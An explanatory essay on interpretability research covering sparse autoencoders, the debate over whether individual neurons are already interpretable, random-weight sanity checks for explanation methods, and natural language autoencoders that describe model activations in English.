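A sparse autoencoder is the single-layer counterpart of the crosscoder mentioned earlier, and likewise rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few learned features. Let x be the list of activations in one layer. The autoencoder turns x into a longer list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. It then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

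x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction of length 1, which the autoencoder learns. (Most versions also add a constant.) Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this loss as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

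The penalty pushes the autoencoder to separate the concepts that the neurons mix. In the made-up network, a cat produces the activations (1, 1, 0, 0). If each feature copied one neuron, the autoencoder could rebuild these activations perfectly with two features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. But one feature pointing in the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) can do the same at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a feature for cats, even without labels that identify them.

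The penalty also makes the rebuilt activations slightly too weak. If λ is 0.2, the loss is lowest when the cat feature has a strength of 1.31 instead of 1.41, which gives activations of (0.93, 0.93, 0, 0). No value of λ helps with the picture of a car and a flower, because a cat and a chair would produce the same activations, (1, 1, 1, 1).

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found curve detectors in InceptionV1's early layers that filled gaps in the set earlier researchers had found among its neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into features that were easier to name. These results support superposition, or at least count against the view that neurons hold everything worth finding. They aren't conclusive, because an autoencoder with many spare features can also split a neuron that has a single broad function.

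### How a feature gets its label

An autoencoder produces features as numbered directions without names. To name a feature, researchers collect the texts or images that activate it most strongly and look for what these examples have in common. A person can do this for a few dozen features, but when there are thousands, researchers ask a language model to write the labels.

Researchers can then score a label by giving it to another model, which uses only the label to predict how active the feature will be on each word of a text. The score reflects how closely the predictions follow the real activations. This is better than asking whether a label sounds right, because a vague label leads to poor predictions.

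Researchers at OpenAI first used this method on neurons, with discouraging results. They had GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%. In the same year, Anthropic had a human rater score neurons in its small language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Partly because of such results, much of the field turned to labelling autoencoder features instead.

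A good label doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found something the model learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

### What the reconstruction loses

Researchers can check how much an autoencoder misses by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next word.

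Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made the model only about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit through several layers requires several autoencoders, and their errors may add up.

Bushnaq thought that many people had missed this because of how papers reported their results. A common measure compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from deleting the layer's activations. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 10 when we set the activations to zero and to 2.4 when we use the reconstruction. The autoencoder has "recovered" 95% of the loss. But deleting the activations damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison, and a rise from 2.0 to 2.4 can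 be the difference between a strong model and a much weaker one. Leo Gao replied that he agreed the usual measure gives misleadingly large numbers. Neel Nanda also thought the estimate seemed right, but he pointed out that it is hard to convert a loss into computing power and that nobody really knew how to judge an autoencoder's quality.

Even a much better reconstruction would face an objection similar to Rudin's case against surrogates. Researchers who label an autoencoder's features are studying a network trained to imitate the model, so they may explain the imitation rather than the model. By then, Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, but others wanted to return to the model's own neurons.

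### The V shape

In a 26,000-word essay, Cammarata, who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, argued for going back. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata re-examined the InceptionV1 neuron and found that it detects a V shape, which cat faces and car fronts have in common. If so, the neuron had always detected a single feature, and it seemed to mix two because researchers had sorted its pictures into the categories people use, cats and cars.

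A comment on *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* had already raised this possibility. It describes a hypothetical researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds part of a model that tracks entropy. This part becomes more active when a system gets warmer, but also when two separate gases mix. The researcher wrongly concludes that it is polysemantic because they lack the concept that connects the two cases.

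Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, also rejects the other main piece of evidence, the car that seemed to be stored among dog neurons. If the network had stored the car there, some later neuron should combine the dog neurons to recover it, as the cat formula does in the made-up network above. Cammarata says no later neuron does this, and knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

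The essay proposes that most apparent polysemanticity comes from what it calls recursive generalization, rather than superposition. As training continues, a neuron's function branches into related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These functions might look unrelated in the finished neuron, but observing it during training could show how one led to another.

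The best evidence in the essay comes from retraining the image network. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the model size and training data the same but changed the architecture in ways that other engineers had already adopted to help deep layers learn. After retraining, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, the new one should have been hard to interpret too, because the new network had no more neurons. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had neurons that responded to broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but did not seem to combine unrelated things in one neuron.

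This is a good argument about the late layers of one family of image networks, although it relies on people's judgement of what is easy to interpret. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that the neurons in AlexNet, another early image network, are less complete and harder to understand than principal components, the combinations of neurons along which activations vary most. Cammarata could answer that AlexNet is old and that newer designs are easier to interpret, which would limit the claim to the networks people most want to understand.

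### Ninety per cent of the neurons in a language model

In current language models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign may serve a different function. Cammarata therefore counts neuron poles, two for each neuron. The essay's estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, are very different from the 2023 figures.

| Model | Year | What researchers measured | Result |
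|---|---|---|---|
| Small one-layer model | 2023 | Median rating of a neuron by a person | 0 out of 14 |
| GPT-2 | 2023 | Neurons whose label captures over half the variance | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron poles with two related jobs | about 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron poles not yet understood | about 2–4% |

The table's rows use different tests, so they don't show a rise from 1.7% to 90%. A label for GPT-2 had to predict how a neuron's activation went up and down. A pole in Qwen3-32B needed only one main function, "often with small related offshoots". Many neurons could pass the second test and fail the first.

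Cammarata says that the audits are preliminary and that the result depends on what counts as one thing and which activations are too weak to count. One neuron fires strongly for Donald Trump and weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. If we count the weak activations, both neurons have several related jobs. The tools also make mistakes. The one that audited the Titanic neuron reported unrelated jobs because it only looked at earlier words, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons had no arbitrary mixtures in their strong activations. Cammarata offers all these numbers as a rough indication, and says that early reviewers felt lost without one.

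### Testing the neurons

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested the neurons of a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 10, 2026). This mixture-of-experts model divides most of its neurons into groups called experts. A component called the router chooses a few experts to process each token (a word or part of a word).

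They first asked how many neurons matter at a time. For each token, they kept the strongest activations in the chosen experts and set the weakest 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, which supports ignoring weak activations when labelling neurons. But Bushnaq's warning about small changes in loss applies here as much as to autoencoders.

Next, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, then gave the descriptions to another model. That model could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also use a description to simulate a neuron's activations. When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted the simulated activations, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage, at least where the neuron was strongly active. Finally, the model used the descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly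 than any text in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds. One of the neurons in the study fires for Colorado and, rarely, for tornadoes. On random text, the description "places in the American West" would do almost as well as "Colorado", because such text seldom mentions either. Passages about Utah would separate the two descriptions. Leaving out the tornadoes would barely lower accuracy, because they come up rarely. The simulation is a stricter test because the description has to replace the neuron while the model is running. Writing new passages is also a stricter test. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

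Two weeks later, on November 23, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's Fellows programme, published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examined what a neuron adds to the model's calculation as well as what makes it fire. A neuron in a language model always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by an activation that varies with the text. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". The neuron looks clearly polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire, and an automated description produced that way didn't mention the name.

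Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them are related to the fact. In their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

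None of this required an autoencoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as the ones autoencoders learn. That removes one of the main reasons for training a second network, at least for the layers that contain neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suspects that superposition in language models occurs instead in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer receives and adds to. The residual stream needs more compression, and Linsefors thinks that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference. If this is right, researchers could interpret the neurons directly but would still need a way to separate the features in the residual stream.

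### What the critics dispute

Some readers called the essay a turning point for science, and others were unimpressed. According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University said that it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier, though a year earlier he had written in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the field's success stories were multiplying fast. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought the essay would mislead the public, because by his estimate less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models is understood.

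Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be reasonable, because a label for a neuron is a small part of an explanation. In the network that added modulo 113, 433 of the 512 neurons (about 85%) followed a simple formula. Someone could have labelled all 433 correctly without knowing that the network was doing addition. To know that, they would also have had to work out how the neurons' contributions combine. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and says the news is not a full solution.

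The combinations are also large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the ablation test to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of standard models it compares, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1. Even with a perfect label for every neuron, nobody could follow 286,000 of them for each token.

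inneratom-ai also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one part of their model alone in the ablation, an expert that processes every token. When the count includes that expert, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If one ranks all the active neurons together, the model needs about 12% to stay within the same limit. This weakens the result without overturning it, because most of the neurons still make little difference to any one token.

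Another criticism is that models may not need to have readable parts at all, even if the labels are readable. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that even if superposition is true, many features might match no concept people would recognise. The same could be true of neurons. Cammarata's estimates suggest that most neurons do match recognisable concepts, but the 2% to 4% that nobody understands may matter disproportionately, because a model's unfamiliar behaviour could easily depend on them.

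### The same neuron in other texts

Researchers choose a label by looking at examples, so the label depends on which examples they had. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and others showed this problem in BERT, an early language model from Google. They found that the sentences that activated a neuron most often shared an obvious theme. When they repeated the search in a different collection of texts, the same neuron often seemed to have a different theme. A researcher with only one collection would have had no reason to doubt the label. Shone and Dunlap list this among the reasons why people gave up on interpreting individual neurons.

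Larger collections reduce the problem, but even ten billion tokens aren't enough if all the text is of ordinary kinds. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that people wanted interpretability largely to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen. The post suggests testing labels on gibberish, on prompts written to get around a model's safety training, on the instructions companies give their models, and on invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than we could learn by reading the prompt.

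The way a model divides its texts can have a similar effect. Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model can look very selective because the router sends them only certain tokens. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens in two such models with an ordinary sorting method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

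### What "V shape" has to predict

Once we know which two kinds of picture a neuron responds to, we can easily find something they have in common. Cat faces and car fronts both contain a V, but both also have a pair of round, shiny things side by side, and both are roughly symmetrical. Any of these features could serve as the neuron's label, and each would fit every cat and car that anyone has looked at. To choose between them, we need pictures that have some of these features but not others.

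| Picture | "Cat face or car front" | "V shape" | "Two round things side by side" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | fires | fires | fires |
| Front of a car | fires | fires | fires |
| Cocktail glass | silent | fires | silent |
| Pair of spectacles | silent | silent | fires |
| Cat's face with the V painted out | fires | silent | fires |

The first two rows are the original evidence and don't help us choose between the labels. Each of the other three could prove at least one label wrong.

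Researchers have tried something like this before. *What are polysemantic neurons* considers whether a neuron that fires for cats and cars might really detect sleekness. If so, pictures of snakes and ferrets should also activate it. According to the article, experiments that generated many pictures to strongly activate such neurons produced only cats and cars. That counts against sleekness, but it is less clear what it means for the V, because a generated cat's face also contains one. If the neuron responded only to the V, though, we would expect some of the pictures to show a V that belonged to neither a cat nor a car.

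Suppose the cocktail glass doesn't activate the neuron. A defender of the label could say that the V has to be the right size, or that it needs fur or polished metal around it. Such conditions may well hold, since neurons in the later layers of an image network usually respond to combinations of features. But each condition makes the label longer and reduces the number of new pictures it applies to. With enough conditions, "V shape" would predict the same responses as "cat face or car front", and the claim that the neuron detects one thing would no longer add any information.

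The weights provide a further test that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of pictures. If the neuron detects a V, its strongest inputs should come from neurons for slanted edges, arranged so that the edges meet at the bottom. If it combines two separate detectors, we should find one set of inputs for eyes and fur and another for headlights and grilles. We can then ablate the neuron to check what the rest of the network uses it for. Removing a V detector should make the network worse at recognising cats, cars and other things with a V in them, such as foxes.

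## Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

One way to test an explanation method is to apply it to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the method gives much the same explanation for this network as for a trained one, the explanation is not evidence of what the trained network learned. The best-known precedent is a neuroscience study in which fMRI analysis, without correction for multiple comparisons, showed apparent brain activity in a dead salmon.

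### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues describe an experiment they first presented in 2009. They put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what each person was feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with that during rest, separately for each voxel, one of the small cubes that make up a scan. A cluster of voxels in the salmon's brain cavity seemed to respond to the photographs, as did a smaller region in its spinal column.

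The researchers had used a threshold of p < 0.001, which a voxel with no real response should pass about once in 1,000 tests. This is strict for a single test but not for a whole scan. Suppose we run 10,000 tests where there is nothing to find, with an error rate of 1% in each. We should expect

10,000 × 0.01 = 100

false findings. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so even an error rate of 0.1% would give about 130.

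The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false finding in 10,000 tests below 5%, we would count only results with p < 0.000005. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict corrections, and the salmon's responses disappeared. All the major software packages offered such corrections, but about a quarter of the relevant studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 didn't use one.

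Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake when they search thousands of activations for one that matches a concept. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. Some of its internal quantities correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Méloux and colleagues deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect these correlations to remain significant after correction.

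Other false findings are harder to remove. Unlike a dead salmon, a random network responds to its inputs, so an explanation of it can pass every test against chance and still reveal nothing about the effects of training.

### Pictures of which pixels matter

Saliency maps are heat maps that show which pixels matter to a model's output. The simplest kind shows the gradient, or slope, at each pixel. Gradient-times-input multiplies that gradient by the pixel's value, and Integrated Gradients ends with a similar multiplication. Guided Backprop sets negative gradients to zero as it works backwards through the network. GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from Guided Backprop.

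Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested these methods by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. After each replacement, they made a new map and compared it with the one from the trained network. Their main measure was rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels from least to most important. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. They calculated it with and without the plus and minus signs of the pixels' scores, and also used two measures of visual similarity, one of which compares the directions of edges.

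| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Map changes |
| Guided Backprop | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | Almost no change |
| Gradient-times-input | Looks similar, but signs change |
| Integrated Gradients | Looks similar, but signs change |

A made-up image with four pixels shows how a map can look similar when the network behind it has changed completely.

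| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Slope, trained network | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Slope × brightness, trained | 0 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Slope, random network | −3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Slope × brightness, random | 0 | 0 | 6 | −9 |

The black pixels score zero whatever the network does, and the brightest pixel gets the largest score in both maps. If we ignore the signs, the pixels come in the same order and the rank correlation is 1, but with the signs it is −0.33. In the real experiments, the correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map.

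Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the labels but could only guess on new images. The maps from Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. An edge detector, which finds outlines without a model, produced very similar pictures. They point out that a map that stays the same when diagnoses are randomly assigned to CT scans cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

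Later studies narrowed this criticism. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the multiplication by the input and found that the maps then did change when the weights were randomized, except with methods such as Guided Backprop that modify the gradients during backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the comparison has to rule out other reasons why two maps might look alike. For example, if an image contains only one object on an empty background, two very different networks may both respond to that object. On tasks designed to avoid this problem, Guided Backprop did as well as the plain gradient. But if a map of an ordinary photograph stays the same when the network's weights change, it is of little use for finding a fault in those weights.

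### Autoencoders trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of those models. Some versions had entirely random weights, while another kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

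For each autoencoder, a language model wrote labels for 100 features. It was then given passages with certain words marked and used each feature's label to judge whether the marks were in the right places. The scores for trained and random models were far closer to each other than to the control's scores. Standard measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations also did not clearly distinguish trained from random models.

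The features of trained and random models did differ. In one random model, a feature fired for the word "trainers" and another for "papers". Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over the vocabulary. A feature that fires for only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally for eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise this way. Some accurately labeled features in trained models fired for many different tokens, while those in random models mostly fired for one or a few.

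An average label score does not show this difference, because a label such as "the word 'trainers'" is easy to get right. Not every random feature was this simple to describe. One fired for the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov, and its label began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts".

### What random weights leave intact

Defenders of autoencoders can reply that random networks preserve much of the structure of their input. Suppose the activations entering a layer are a sum of two features, with strengths f₁ and f₂ and directions d₁ and d₂:

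x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂

If the layer multiplies x by a matrix of weights W, the result is

Wx = f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂)

Multiplying by W changes the features' directions but not their strengths, so an autoencoder may find the same two features whether W is trained or random. Real networks also contain steps that aren't simple multiplications, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random networks kept much of this structure and sometimes seemed to make it more pronounced.

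The label "trainers" can therefore be true even of a random network. The feature fires for that word and would do so again on new text, whereas the apparent activity in the salmon's voxels would not recur. So the reply holds for claims about what information the activations contain. Someone who only wants to detect a word can use the feature whether or not the network learned it.

A high label score doesn't show that training produced the feature, or that the model uses it to choose its output. Those claims need other evidence, such as a comparison with random weights for the first and an intervention for the second. Heap and colleagues say only that a high average label score is not enough to show that autoencoders find learned features in trained models. They don't deny that autoencoders find them.

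Earlier researchers had found that a simple probe could predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations, and took this as a sign that the model had something like a map of the world. Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with this comparison on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and still explained about 38% after passing through layers with random weights. By the end of the network, the trained layers did better than 100 random versions, so they had learned something about geography, but much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings. The embeddings are learned too, so the result doesn't show that the model never learned the map.

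Méloux and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT, with less favorable results for the probes. Probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative were clearly more accurate than guessing in every layer of the trained model, but their accuracy was not distinguishable in any layer from that of probes on copies with random weights.

### Explanations as estimates

In December 2025, Méloux and colleagues proposed that researchers treat every explanation as a statistical estimate, like the result of a clinical trial. A researcher would first state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. For a probe, the question might be whether a review is positive, the allowed explanations might be weighted sums of activations, and the error might be the share of reviews the probe gets wrong. The researcher would then report the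 error, how much the result varies, and how it compares with stated alternatives.

For the comparison, the researcher applies the same method to B altered networks and counts how many score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

p = (1 + number that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 30 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 31/101, or about 0.31, and the result is no evidence of learning. If none do, p is about 0.0099. Twenty random networks are enough for p to fall below 0.05 in a single test. But testing many layers makes a false positive more likely, as it did with the salmon. With twelve layers, the Bonferroni correction requires p to be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks.

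The choice of alternative matters because each one answers a different question.

| What the researcher alters | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|
| All the weights | Whether the result depends on training |
| All the weights except the embeddings | Whether the layers add to what the embeddings contain |
| The labels given to a probe | Whether the probe would fit any labels equally well |
| The amount of training | When the result first appears |

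Méloux and colleagues also ask researchers to repeat the analysis with different data and random starting points, and to report the range of results. When several explanations fit equally well, as with the XOR network described earlier, they want researchers to report all of them. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, and studies of what people understand.

Some researchers would rather fix each faulty method than adopt a general statistical procedure. Méloux and colleagues reply that most fixes so far have been statistical anyway, such as limiting how complicated a probe can be. A more serious problem is that researchers can choose questions that favour their preferred explanation. The proposal doesn't prevent this and only requires them to make their choice visible.

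Fitting a trained network better than a random one is also a low bar for an explanation, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. Both "V shape" and "cat face or car front" would probably describe the neuron in InceptionV1 much better than the same neuron with random weights. The comparison could show that training gave the neuron its function, but not which label is right.

### Random parts and repeated runs

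Several studies from 2026 apply controls of this kind. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version the feature directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another they could move only a limited distance from those values. If the usual scores measure whether an autoencoder has found the model's real features, these versions should score much worse than a fully trained autoencoder.

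| Test | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts in the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Reconstruction (variance explained) | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The differences are small, but the partly random versions could still learn a good deal. The version with limited movement could turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room to adapt in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. A test on artificial data is harder to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, chiefly the most common ones.

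Label scores also depend on how researchers produce them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the collection of texts, the examples drawn from it, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. These choices affected the scores more than differences between the autoencoders did. A difference such as 0.87 versus 0.90 is therefore hard to interpret without a range for each number.

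Some methods do distinguish trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features directly in each model's activations, without training an autoencoder, and repeats the search on a random copy of the model. On its scale, 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Random weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 |

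With a cut-off of 0.75, the search found none of the 175 features in the random copies of Qwen and Gemma, and 11 in the random copy of Mistral. The study attributes the random copies' above-chance scores to similarities between the input embeddings that remain when the weights are random. A researcher who compared the trained models only with chance would have mistakenly attributed that part of the score to training.

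Another check is to train the autoencoder again from a different random start and see whether the same features come back. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features came back in an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that separate runs agree. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders on a small network that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, and at that point separate runs agreed no more than random sets of directions would. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, to 2.44 times the random level.

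In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 45% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and 8% in at most 5%. Removing recurring features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many features that did not recur. The researchers also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The labels could again score highly, but the features did not recur across runs, so recurrence distinguished the trained model from the random one when label scores did not.

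A feature that fails to recur across runs may still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs occupied much the same region of the activation space, although their individual directions differed. Each run divided that region in its own way, so the labels for its parts were not reproducible.

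## Translating a model's activations into English

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in English, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces numbered features that researchers have to label afterwards. One language model describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. A description scores higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic uses it to look for problems in new versions of its language model, Claude, before release. Researchers have found real faults with the help of the descriptions, but many of the claims in them are false.

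### From an activation to a text and back

The method uses three copies of a language model. The first is the target, which researchers want to understand, and its weights stay fixed. They run it on a text and record its activation at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. The second copy, the verbalizer, is prompted to write a description, with the activation inserted in the prompt where a word's embedding would go. The third, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description and outputs a list of numbers the same length as the activation.

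Call the activation h, the description z and the reconstructor's output R(z). Training tries to make this loss as small as possible:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The average runs over many activations and over the descriptions that the verbalizer writes for them. To report the result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstructor produced (0.8, 0.6). The squared error would be 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the average error were also 0.08, and always guessing h̄ gave an average error of 0.4, the fraction of variance explained would be 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

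The reconstructor learns in the usual way, through small changes to its weights that bring its output closer to h. The verbalizer can't learn this way because its output is words, which can't be changed by small amounts, so it is trained with reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those with the smallest reconstruction errors.

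### What keeps the text readable

The loss does not require a description to be true, or even readable. Gibberish would score perfectly if the reconstructor could decode it. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the fraction of variance explained went up.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next, ending with the role of the last token. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This stage alone typically brings the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.

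The main training also adds a penalty that grows as the verbalizer's word choices move away from what they were after the warm start. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) stresses that the warm start and this penalty keep the descriptions in fluent English, not the reconstruction loss. Neither checks whether a description is accurate. Claude is given the text but not the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what a model might be tracking, and the penalty keeps the verbalizer close to those guesses whether or not they are correct.

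### Editing a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The description of the model's activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

To test this, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

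Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They then added a multiple of Δ to the model's real activation at the end of the first line. In one run, the poem ended "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The intervention worked about half the time, and some of the other endings made little sense. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the smaller Haiku 3.5.

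This is good evidence that the activation influences the rhyme and that the reconstructor can turn the word "mouse" into a suitable change. It doesn't show that the rest of the description is accurate, and the description also quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket" that appeared nowhere in the prompt. The change might also have made the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned to.

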